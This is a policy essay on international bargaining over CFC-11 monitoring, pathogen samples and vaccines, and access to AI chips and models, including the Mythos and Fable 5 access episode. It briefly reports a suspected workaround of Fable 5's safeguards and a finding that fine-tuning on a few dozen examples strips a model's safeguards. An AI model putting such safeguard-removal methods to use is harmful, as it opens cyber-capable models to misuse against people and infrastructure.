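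Old foam and refrigerators leak CFC-11, and these leaks should shrink over time. But after 2012, the amount of the gas in the atmosphere fell only half as fast as before. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, most likely because of new production. Samples from Hawaii suggested that the additional emissions came from eastern Asia.

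That July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese foam companies had admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues then examined measurements from a South Korean and a Japanese island downwind of China, and used weather models to trace the polluted air to its source. In 2019 they reported that eastern China's emissions had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. They could not locate the rest because large parts of the world have no suitable monitoring stations.

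China inspected foam factories, prosecuted offenders and tightened its monitoring. Two studies published in 2021 found that by 2019 both global and eastern Chinese emissions had fallen back to about their earlier levels. The Chinese government said it had found far less illegal production than the air measurements implied, and members never formally found China in breach of the treaty.

The measurements did not require China to admit anyone to its factories, so they avoided the conflict between detection and disclosure. However, finding the new emissions took about five years, and the method works only where someone is measuring the air. At their November 2026 meeting, members discussed new stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on arrangements for the host countries. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reported a WMO warning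 that scientists are losing the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery. The atmosphere also contains more HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, than countries' reports account for. This discrepancy is still unexplained, and members have so far asked for more analysis and for governments to share data voluntarily.

### The state of the ozone layer

The treaty's scientists assess the ozone layer every four years. In their last full report, in 2022, they projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if countries kept their current policies. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the level of ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica has fallen about a third of the way back to what it was before the hole appeared. The next full report is due at the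 end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole, however, was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, covering 27.1 million square kilometres at its peak. NOAA (2026) attributed its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica, which kept the air cold enough for ozone to break down. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 level. NOAA and NASA scientists still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century.

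An exemption in the treaty could delay the ozone layer's recovery. Factories may still make ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials for other chemicals, such as plastics. Members allowed this because they assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) challenge that assumption in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reported that these emissions, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay recovery by up to ten years, into the 2070s.

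## Virus samples and vaccines: from the 2007 dispute to the Pandemic Agreement

Members of the Montreal Protocol could press outsiders to join by refusing to trade with them. Poorer countries rarely have such power over richer ones, but in 2007 Indonesia had samples of a dangerous influenza virus that it could withhold. Vaccine makers needed the samples, and Indonesia had no assurance of getting the vaccines. Governments have negotiated over exchanging samples for vaccines ever since, and in December 2026 they still had not agreed on terms.

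Making a vaccine against a new flu strain starts when a laboratory near the outbreak isolates the virus from a patient and sends it to one of a few WHO reference laboratories. Scientists there compare it with earlier strains and prepare a safer version that grows well in hens' eggs, and manufacturers then grow that version in bulk. For some newer vaccines, a company needs only the virus's genetic sequence. Chinese scientists published the sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled its vaccine design two days later. Sharing samples and sequences quickly therefore saves lives, but they can also help someone make a weapon.

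### Indonesia stops sending samples

By early 2007 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. Indonesia had been sending samples to a WHO network whose laboratories had shared flu viruses freely since 1952. Indonesian officials then learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. WHO's 2005 guidance said the network would not pass on viruses without permission from the country that supplied them, but nobody had asked Indonesia.

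Siti Fadilah Supari, Indonesia's health minister, stopped the shipments. She argued that Indonesia was giving away viruses that companies would use to make vaccines it could not afford, and that rich countries had already reserved most of the vaccine the world's factories could produce in a pandemic. She cited the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty that recognises each country's rights over the genetic resources in its territory.

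Other governments replied that Indonesia was putting everyone at risk, including Indonesians. Without recent samples, scientists could not tell whether the virus was becoming more contagious or whether trial vaccines still matched it. But the International Health Regulations, the main treaty on outbreaks, require countries to report information and do not require them to share samples, so these governments had no clear legal claim to them.

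The 2009 flu pandemic confirmed Supari's prediction about supply. Rich countries had contracts for most of the early vaccine, and the 78 million donated doses that WHO sent to 77 countries mostly arrived after the worst had passed. But Indonesia's refusal to share samples had no effect on who could make the vaccine, because the new virus first appeared in Mexico and the United States. Manufacturers need a virus from only one source, so a country that withholds samples has leverage only while it is the sole source or if every other country with the virus withholds them too.

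### The influenza framework of 2011

The World Health Assembly settled the dispute in May 2011 by adopting the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. The framework works through contracts between WHO and whoever receives the viruses, and is not itself a treaty. Morich, Strobeyko and colleagues (2026) examine these contracts in detail in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*.

Laboratories inside the WHO network share pandemic flu viruses under one standard contract. A company or university outside the network has to sign a different contract and promise something in return. A vaccine maker's options include donating doses, reserving doses for WHO at an affordable price, and licensing its technology to producers in developing countries. The model contract suggests at least 10 percent of production for a donation and at least 10 percent for a reservation, but these percentages are negotiable.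 Many manufacturers have agreed to provide 10 percent of production in total, with 8 percent donated and 2 percent reserved. Other companies have promised fixed quantities, such as 250,000 diagnostic kits or 25 million syringes, while some universities are only required to "consider contributing".

Companies that use the network also pay an annual contribution, which they divide among themselves according to their sales of seasonal flu products. They have paid $355 million since 2012, or 97 percent of what they owed. The yearly total was about $28 million until 2025, when it rose to $33.7 million. That was less than 0.4 percent of that year's estimated $9 billion market for seasonal flu vaccines. The money pays for disease surveillance and planning, among other things. WHO depends heavily on voluntary donations for its other work, so a steady income from industry is a considerable achievement.

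Nobody knows whether the companies would hand over the vaccines, because no flu pandemic has occurred since 2011. The contracts give some reason for doubt. The legal scholar Michelle Rourke found that many contain broad, confidential clauses excusing a company from its duties in exceptional circumstances. Some define those circumstances to include pandemic influenza, so a company could be excused during the kind of emergency the contract was meant for. Some contracts provide for binding arbitration and others only for conciliation, and WHO would struggle to pursue disputes with many large companies at once.

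The contracts also delayed the sharing of viruses, because a laboratory could not pass on a sample until the recipient had signed. WHO therefore introduced a notice that lets shipments go ahead during negotiations. The duties in the contracts apply only to physical material, so a company that works from a published genetic sequence can avoid them.

### COVAX and the queue for COVID-19 vaccines

The framework covers only influenza, so when COVID-19 appeared in 2020 no rule gave poorer countries a share of the vaccines. WHO, Gavi and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, set up COVAX to buy vaccines for many countries at once.

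COVAX planned to order several candidate vaccines before anyone knew which would work, so that no member depended on a single candidate. Richer countries would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for the doses of 92 poorer economies with about half the world's people. Members would receive doses in proportion to their populations until each had enough for 20 percent of its people.

COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than 1 billion. By then more than 70 percent of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than 10 percent in low-income countries.

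Rich governments joined COVAX as insurance but also bought directly from manufacturers. Anthony So and Joshua Woo reported in the *BMJ* that governments had reserved 7.48 billion doses by mid-November 2020, just over half of them for high-income countries, which had 14 percent of the world's population. Each of these governments was better off with its own contract, whatever the others did, and together they took the first places in the queue for doses.

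COVAX could not sign early contracts on the same scale because its funding arrived late. By the end of 2020 it had raised about $2.4 billion for the poorer economies, while the United States had committed more than $10 billion to its own vaccine programme. COVAX relied heavily on one low-cost producer, the Serum Institute of India. In March 2021, as infections in India surged, the Indian government halted most vaccine exports, and shipments to COVAX did not resume until November. UNICEF expected the halt and other delays to leave COVAX 190 million doses short by the end of June. The United States and the European Union also restricted exports. The late funding probably did the most harm, because COVAX would have depended less on India if it had signed more contracts early.

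Rich countries later donated surplus doses, but often too close to their expiry date. Poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses in December 2021 alone, mostly for that reason. COVAX had delivered nearly 2 billion doses when it closed at the end of 2023, two years after its target date.

### What the Pandemic Agreement promises

The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it will bind only countries that ratify it, and it needs 60 ratifications to take effect. Countries cannot sign it yet because governments must first agree on an annex setting up a system for Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS).

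The agreement already outlines the exchange. Countries are to quickly share samples and sequences of pathogens with pandemic potential. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer is to aim to give WHO access to 20 percent of its vaccines, medicines and tests as they are produced. It must donate at least 10 percent of its production and reserve the rest of WHO's share for sale at affordable prices. WHO would distribute the products according to risk and need.

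Manufacturers made roughly 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021. If all of them had followed this rule, WHO would have received

0.20 × 11 billion = 2.2 billion doses

including at least 1.1 billion as gifts. That is more than twice what COVAX delivered that year. The timing matters as much as the total, because a share of current production would have arrived from the first month, without waiting for rich countries to finish their orders.

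The arithmetic assumes that every manufacturer takes part and that governments allow the doses to be exported. A company's contract with WHO would not stop its government from banning exports, as India did in 2021, and the company could then argue that the ban was beyond its control.

### Where the annex stood after November 2026

Negotiators began work on the annex in mid-2025 with a deadline of May 2026. In the last two months of 2025, their draft grew from 7 to 37 pages as governments put back everything the chairs had left out. On 1 May 2026, WHO (2026) announced that members needed more time, and the Assembly gave them until May 2027.

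Both sides include countries that make vaccines. The Africa Group, which speaks for 47 countries, often works with the Group for Equity. That group's 33 members include Indonesia and Bangladesh, but also China, India and Brazil, all of which make vaccines. The European Union leads the other side, which includes most high-income producers.

In July the two sides put forward rival designs, which Buder (2026) compares in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*. Under the Africa Group's federated model, samples and raw data would stay with national or regional institutions, and users would have to accept binding terms before getting access. The EU's hybrid model would connect existing laboratories and databases through common rules, with several kinds of access. Both include a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, binding contracts, and a permanent identifier for each sample and its sequences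 so that others can trace them.

Negotiators met again for a week in September. They began another round in early November and suspended it until January 2027. Third World Network's *Would the Global South get medicines within 48 hours of market entry?* (2026) gives the fullest account, though the group campaigns for the poorer countries' position.

| Issue | Africa Group and many developing countries | EU and many richer countries | After the November round |
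|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogens covered | A closed definition, so that duties are clear | An open definition | Broad support for using both a list and risk criteria, with key wording unsettled |
| Telling WHO about a new pathogen | "In a timely manner" or as soon as possible | Within 48 hours | Unsettled |
| Laboratories | Each government chooses its own | WHO checks their abilities first | Agreement to create the network, but not on who belongs |
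| Sequence databases | Users accept terms first | Access stays as open as possible | Not discussed in November |
| User contracts | Full standard contracts, binding from the start | Minimum terms, with lighter duties for early research | Unsettled |
| Governance | A strong role for WHO and the treaty's members | More flexibility for companies and researchers | Members will oversee the system, but the powers of WHO and an advisory group remain unsettled |

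The definition of a pathogen affects what each side owes. According to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), another Third World Network report, some richer countries wanted samples of pathogens that might cause an international emergency short of a pandemic, but were unwilling to promise vaccines or medicines in such an emergency. A delegate from a developing country said that countries could not accept a duty to share early without early benefits. In November, China asked whether richer countries, which wanted news of pathogens within 48 hours, would share new products within 48 hours of their reaching the market. The comparison is rhetorical, because sending a notice takes minutes and production takes months, but it illustrates the poorer countries' complaint that they would have to deliver first.

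Reporting a new variant early can also harm the country that reports it. South Africa promptly announced the Omicron variant in November 2021, and dozens of governments responded by banning travellers from southern Africa.

Poorer countries want to solve this timing problem with contracts. Nearly every regional bloc called for them when talks resumed in September, as Cullinan reported in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (2026). More than 80 countries had submitted draft contracts the previous December. The EU objects that heavy obligations from the first day of research would burden small companies and encourage users to bypass the system. Its negotiator, Americo Zampetti, warned that ideological polarisation could wreck the agreement, according to Cullinan's *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’* (2026).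 Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group in November, said a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience" would not earn trust, as Cullinan reported in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026).

Drug companies want quick access to samples and sequences, with few conditions. In 2022 their main international association offered to reserve part of production for vulnerable people in poorer countries. The offer is close to the agreement's terms, but companies have resisted making such commitments compulsory. Laboratories worry about paperwork, because if each transfer needs its own contract, they and WHO could face hundreds of contracts in the middle of an outbreak. Morich and colleagues suggest general terms that would apply automatically to anyone who receives a sample.

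Negotiators have hardly discussed money. The flu framework can charge companies every year because people buy flu vaccine every year, but there is no steady market for products against most other pathogens with pandemic potential. A share of future sales might raise little. Under a similar treaty on crop seeds, such payments raised only $0.8 million in 16 years, 2 percent of the treaty fund's income. Morich and colleagues therefore propose that governments pay at first, perhaps with users paying an annual fee as well. If the system cost $100 million a year and countries paid according to the size of their economies, high-income countries would together pay $64.7 million and low-income countries $0.4 million.

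WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirms the aim of finishing the annex by May 2027. Anne-Claire Amprou, the French diplomat who became co-chair in November, had warned in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) that when talks run long, the people who understand them leave. Delay is hardest on small delegations. Some countries sent 20 to 25 experts to the earlier negotiations, while an African country might send one or two.

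### Whether samples give enough leverage

James Love, who runs the American advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International, wants poorer countries to get vaccines but thinks the annex uses the wrong leverage. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026), he argues that companies can often get a pathogen elsewhere, that proving which sample or sequence a company used may be impractical, and that conditions on data would slow the scientists who need it. He would have governments demand a share of the products when they authorise or buy them, because a company can't sell a vaccine without approval.

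Pakistan, speaking for its region in November, answered that finding a virus somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it. This is true for a careful company that must satisfy shareholders and regulators. But the 2009 pandemic and Moderna's design of a vaccine in two days support Love's main point. Once a virus has crossed a few borders or someone has posted its sequence, its country of origin has little bargaining power left.

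Love's alternative is also difficult because the governments with the most power over manufacturers are those with the largest markets, and several of them oppose strict duties on companies. Poorer countries have small markets, so they bargain with their samples instead. The two methods could work together if large developing countries such as India and Brazil made approval depend on a contract with WHO.

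### American deals outside WHO

The United States left the pandemic talks in January 2025 and WHO a year later. American companies could still sign contracts with WHO, but their government would have no duty under the agreement to support them.

The United States has instead negotiated with countries one at a time. By January 2026 it had made 15 health agreements, mostly with African countries, that offer aid and commercial deals in return for pathogen samples and outbreak data. Kenya signed the first in December 2025. Within days, a consumer group sued and Kenya's High Court suspended the transfer of health data under the deal.

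A government that has just lost much of its foreign health aid may value money now more than a promise of vaccines in a future pandemic. But each deal weakens other countries' bargaining position. If American laboratories can get samples directly from 15 countries, American companies have less reason to accept WHO's terms, and a sixteenth country gains less by holding out. Morich and colleagues also report a concern that dependence on American aid could limit a country's freedom to share data with its neighbours or with WHO.

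The deals need not replace the WHO system. A laboratory can divide a sample or copy a sequence, so a country could supply both the United States and the WHO, and American money may help it find outbreaks sooner. The deals would do harm if their terms restricted other sharing, or if countries got into the habit of telling the United States first.

### Biosecurity conditions

Research with a good purpose can still be misused. In 2011 a Dutch team led by Ron Fouchier reported that it had altered an H5N1 virus from Indonesia until it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The team wanted to know which mutations to watch for. An American advisory board first urged the researchers to leave out key details, then changed its mind, and the Dutch government made Fouchier get an export licence before he published.

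Article 12 of the Pandemic Agreement requires the sharing system to be consistent with laws on biosafety, biosecurity and the export of pathogens, but leaves the content of those laws to each country. Morich and colleagues point out that lengthy export approvals could delay an urgent shipment, and that the ban on biological weapons may also limit what a country can send. They suggest special procedures, or a promise from the receiving government to use and protect the material properly. Both the African and European designs would require a laboratory to sign an agreement covering a sample's intended use, safe handling and any onward transfer.

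Such agreements would do little to control genetic sequences, which anyone can copy and a skilled laboratory can sometimes use to rebuild a virus. The rules for sequence databases, which are still unsettled, therefore matter for security too. GenBank, a large American database, lets people download sequences anonymously. GISAID, which scientists set up in 2008 after the H5N1 dispute, requires users to identify themselves and agree to credit those who supplied the data. Negotiators want registration mainly to trace who owes benefits, but the same records would show who had downloaded a dangerous sequence, though not what they meant to do with it.

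The case for restriction also depends on whether the pathogen is already infecting people. If it is, hiding its sequence would hold back vaccine makers and protect little, because anyone could get the virus from a patient. Publishing the sequence of a virus found only in remote animals brings less immediate benefit and might give a weapon maker something new. The EU wants countries to report such finds even when they pose no active risk, while others want to assess the risk first. Their argument is mostly about sovereignty, but assessing first would also leave time for a security check.

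Samples sent to the United States under a bilateral deal come under American law, which requires laboratories to register before holding the most dangerous pathogens and requires screening for the people who handle them. These controls are stricter than many countries'. But the sending country has to rely on the United States to enforce them, and no shared body checks how the samples are used. Supari raised the same concern in 2008, when she complained that the genetic data from Indonesia's viruses had ended up at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs.

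## Who gets advanced AI chips and models, and on what terms

Poorer countries can bargain with virus samples in the vaccine talks, but few countries have anything comparable to offer in exchange for advanced AI. Nvidia and other American companies design most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and American and Chinese companies train nearly all frontier models (the most capable at a given time). The United States has therefore set most of the terms on which other countries get this technology, and it has changed them often.

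### American chip controls since 2022

Training and running AI models takes a great deal of computing power, which comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell the most advanced of these chips to China. Nvidia designed chips just slow enough not to need a licence, and a year later the government extended the requirement to cover those too.

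In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could have bought chips almost freely, while China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes could have bought almost none. Most other countries would each have been limited to the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027, though a government could have doubled that limit by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls.

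Industry and allied governments protested the rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally repeal most of it until November 2026.

US policy on chip sales to China has also changed direction. In April 2025 the government blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, and in August it agreed to allow them in return for 15 percent of the revenue. That December, President Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the much more powerful H200, with the government taking 25 percent.

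The same administration promotes American AI elsewhere. A July 2025 executive order directed the Commerce Department to support exports of chips, models and security software as a package, with help from federal lenders. In November 2025 the department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia.

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them in data centres abroad. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, took effect on 19 November 2026 and is meant to stop this. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a seller now needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant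 compute to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Data centres already providing such compute have 90 days to get a licence. BIS (2026) presented the rule as compatible with promoting American technology for legitimate commercial use.

The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the values it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is

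12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Data centres that share their workload count as one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States can import the chips into these countries without a licence if the seller reports the transaction.

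### Models that anyone can download

Export controls on chips do not stop models from spreading. Some developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, of their models, and anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models. The strongest now come from Chinese companies and trail the best closed models by some months.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) points to two releases. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model that it said rivalled the leading closed models at a fraction of the cost. In February 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba released the Qwen3.5 family, which included small versions with instructions for running them on a user's own computer.

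Downloading a model is easier than running it. The full version of R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. That is more than the combined memory of eight H100s, and serving a whole country would take many more chips. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the kind of chips AI needs. Small models are less capable, but they can be used in places without such data centres.

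### Choosing who may use Mythos

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. By early June they had used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company then chose about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, looking for those where an attack on their software could cause a catastrophe. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included power, water and health organisations, and suppliers whose code many others rely on.

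On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version for the general public with safeguards against misuse, and kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not specify the danger. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and said the method had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

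On 26 June the US government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*, 2026). Four days later it lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

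Organisations can now apply for Mythos themselves. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing tools that exploit flaws | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
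| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Applicants for the first tier must prove their identity, describe their work and confirm basic security measures. The second tier also requires background checks and proof of competence, such as professional certificates or published research. Anthropic reviews every application for the third tier with the US government. The company normally keeps customers' data to check for misuse, and it can withdraw access from anyone who breaks its policies. Since September 2025 it has also refused to serve companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate.

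These checks are sensible for a tool that can break into power grids, but no international body has a say in them. A foreign electricity company needs permission from a private company, and sometimes from another country's government, to use one of the best available tools for testing its own network.

### Protective uses first

Giving a tool to defenders before attackers can get it is an example of differential technology development, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. Governments and developers would try to speed up technologies that protect people and delay those that endanger them, instead of speeding up or slowing down all technology. For example, it would be better to have reliable DNA screening before benchtop DNA machines become common.

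The order of access matters in software because attackers can use a flaw until someone fixes it. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. Defenders had roughly that long to find the worst flaws, write fixes and persuade people to install them.

According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the bottleneck is now confirming, reporting and fixing software flaws rather than finding them, and the company has offered $35 million in credits for work on open-source software. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where to look. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public. An organisation that takes a month to install updates would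 be exposed for nearly all of that month.

A head start also helps some countries more than others. A fix to Windows protects everyone who installs it, whoever found the flaw, so it is close to a global public good. But software used only by one country's hospitals or tax office may not get checked for flaws unless someone in that country has access to a capable model.

### What leading countries could share

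Many governments want a share of AI's benefits as well as protection from hackers. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, summarises a report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI. The report divides benefit sharing into three forms.

| What countries share | Examples | Whom it suits | Main costs | Misuse risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
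| Development resources | Chips, cloud computing time, data, training | Countries that want to build their own AI | Diverts scarce resources from leading developers | High, because recipients can train or alter models |
| Access to models | Lower prices in poorer countries, export loans | Countries that want quick gains in health, education or farming, and suppliers that want customers | Subsidies, and the work of monitoring users | Moderate, because the supplier can block requests or close accounts |
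| Financial benefits | A share of profits, more aid, a global fund that owns AI shares | Countries that want to choose how to spend the money | Companies and governments give up income, and someone has to run the fund | Low, because no technology changes hands |

Supporters of wider access have different motives. Some want poorer countries to share in economic growth. Others want those countries to have a say in a technology that a few countries now control, and would not consider money alone enough. The leading countries may want allies and customers, or a way to persuade others to accept safety standards.

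Sharing might also make a race between leading countries less dangerous. Suppose two rivals are equally likely to be first to build a powerful system, which is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. By skipping safety tests, one rival could raise its chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, but it would expect to lose 6 from accidents. It would skip the tests, because the higher chance of winning is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the winner had to give the loser 30, winning would be worth 70 and losing 30. The higher chance would then be worth only 0.1 × (70 − 30) = 4, less than the expected loss from accidents, so the rival would run the tests. These numbers are invented, and the argument fails if the rivals do not trust each other to share.

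Clare and colleagues also raise the possibility that such schemes are unnecessary. Companies want customers everywhere, prices are falling quickly, and people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models. That argument is strongest for access to ordinary models, but poor countries are unlikely to get a share of the profits, or large data centres of their own, through the market.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

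*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a more demanding exchange, a Secure Chips Agreement under which a country could import advanced AI chips in large numbers only if it met common safety standards. The agreement is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty's rule that members supply nuclear material only under safeguards.

A country would first regulate its own developers. They would have to assess the risks and notify the government before a very large training run, which Belfield puts at 10²⁶ calculations. They would also have to protect the model's weights from theft and let independent experts test the model. Large data centres would report how customers used their chips.

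A new International AI Agency would set common standards and judge whether each country met them. A country that passed could buy as many advanced chips as it could afford. In return, it would track its chips and refuse to export large quantities of them to countries that had not passed.

Countries outside the agreement would lose the right to buy advanced chips in bulk. They could still buy chips for phones, cars and ordinary computers, since only roughly one in 400,000 chips would be controlled. They could also keep the AI chips they had, but those would be out of date within a few years. A country that later met the standards could start importing again.

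Belfield proposes introducing controls on advanced chips in four stages. First, a registry would record who owns each chip, and reports from six large companies would be enough to start it. Auditors would then check at random that chips were where the registry listed them. Next, manufacturers would add security features to the chips, perhaps including a way to confirm their location or disable them remotely. Members would withhold chips from countries outside the agreement only after these three stages.

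An agreement on advanced chips could start with far fewer members than the Montreal Protocol's trade ban needed to work, because only one to three companies in the world can perform each of several steps in making the chips. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. But a single large supplier outside the group could undermine the agreement, and China is trying to become one.

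Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and domestic chip production, and that it might seem as unfair as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He expects the agency to start without China, but argues that the agreement would still give China a path to buying chips, which the existing controls did not. This argument was stronger in 2024, before Washington offered China the H200 in return for a share of the revenue, with no safety commitments required.

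### Whether buyers can rely on the offer

A country that accepts safety rules in exchange for AI has to trust that the supplier will keep supplying it. Let a be the yearly value of access, c the yearly cost of the commitments, and K the cost of reorganising hospitals, offices and schools around the foreign system. If r is the discount rate and q the yearly risk of being cut off for good, the bargain is worth taking when

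(a − c)/(r + q) > K

Suppose a is 10, c is 4, K is 40 and r is 5 percent. With no risk of a cut-off, the left side is 120 and the country gains 80. With a yearly risk of 5 percent it gains only 20, and with 10 percent it gains nothing.

The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 suggests that the risk is not negligible. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. and announced the same day that it was shutting down a model it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The order made no exception for allies, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the model's safeguards. Foreign customers had broken no rule and could do nothing to get access back. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (Rieger, 2026) describes the shock the order caused in the technology industry.

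The suspension lasted only 18 days, and Anthropic's other models kept working. American companies also lose sales and reputation when their government cuts off customers, so they have reason to resist such cutoffs. Still, a hospital or bank that has to plan for a sudden loss of service will keep a backup, and an open-weight model it runs itself is an obvious choice.

Chips are a safer purchase than access to a model, because a supplier cannot take back a delivered chip by closing an account. But the remote controls in Belfield's third stage would let suppliers cut off the use of chips too. Buyers also need the next generation of chips, and new rules can restrict those purchases. The November 2026 rule took effect on the day it was published, and from then on companies in five countries needed licences to keep buying.

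Belfield's agreement would not fully solve this, because it would forbid suppliers to sell to countries that failed to meet the standards without obliging them to sell to those that passed. The offer would be more credible if suppliers promised to cut off a country only after the agency found a violation. They could also pay for a reserve of computing time outside their control, much as the fuel bank in Kazakhstan insures buyers of reactor fuel. The reserve would have to be large to matter, though, and the United States has shown little interest in giving up the power to act alone.

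### What free models leave to bargain with

A supplier cannot get much in return for a model if a similar one is free. Gomes cites figures showing that the cost of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A government that wants a chatbot for its schools therefore has little reason to accept foreign safety rules to get one.

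Suppliers can still bargain with their newest models and with compute. If open-weight models catch up in 6 to 12 months, an offer of today's best model loses much of its value within a year, so the supplier has to keep offering newer ones. For hacking tools, a lead of a few months may be enough, because defenders gain most by using them first. Compute keeps its value longer, since even a country that relies on open-weight models needs chips to run them. Chips, which Belfield chose, are therefore a stronger basis for an agreement than access to models.

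Countries that want to trade access for safety commitments also have to compete with China, because other countries can download Chinese models without promising anything. If the United States attaches strict conditions to its technology, it may lose customers without making them any safer, as happened to some extent with nuclear exports. The United States and China could avoid undercutting each other only by agreeing on minimum conditions.

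### When shared compute could create a rival

Whether shared chips could create a new rival depends on how many there are. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second and achieves perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so a run of 10²⁶ calculations in that time would need

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips

The 760 chips at the new American threshold would take more than ten years. A poorer country therefore could not compete at that scale with a few hundred chips shared among its universities. By contrast, each of the Gulf deals allows up to 35,000 chips that are more than twice as fast as the H100.

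A small pool still carries some risk of misuse. Gomes cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that training on a few dozen examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. The pool's operator would need to know its users and watch for this kind of training, though people can also do it on their own machines.

Better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs, so any fixed limit will eventually be too high. Belfield says his proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved enough to make huge clusters less important.

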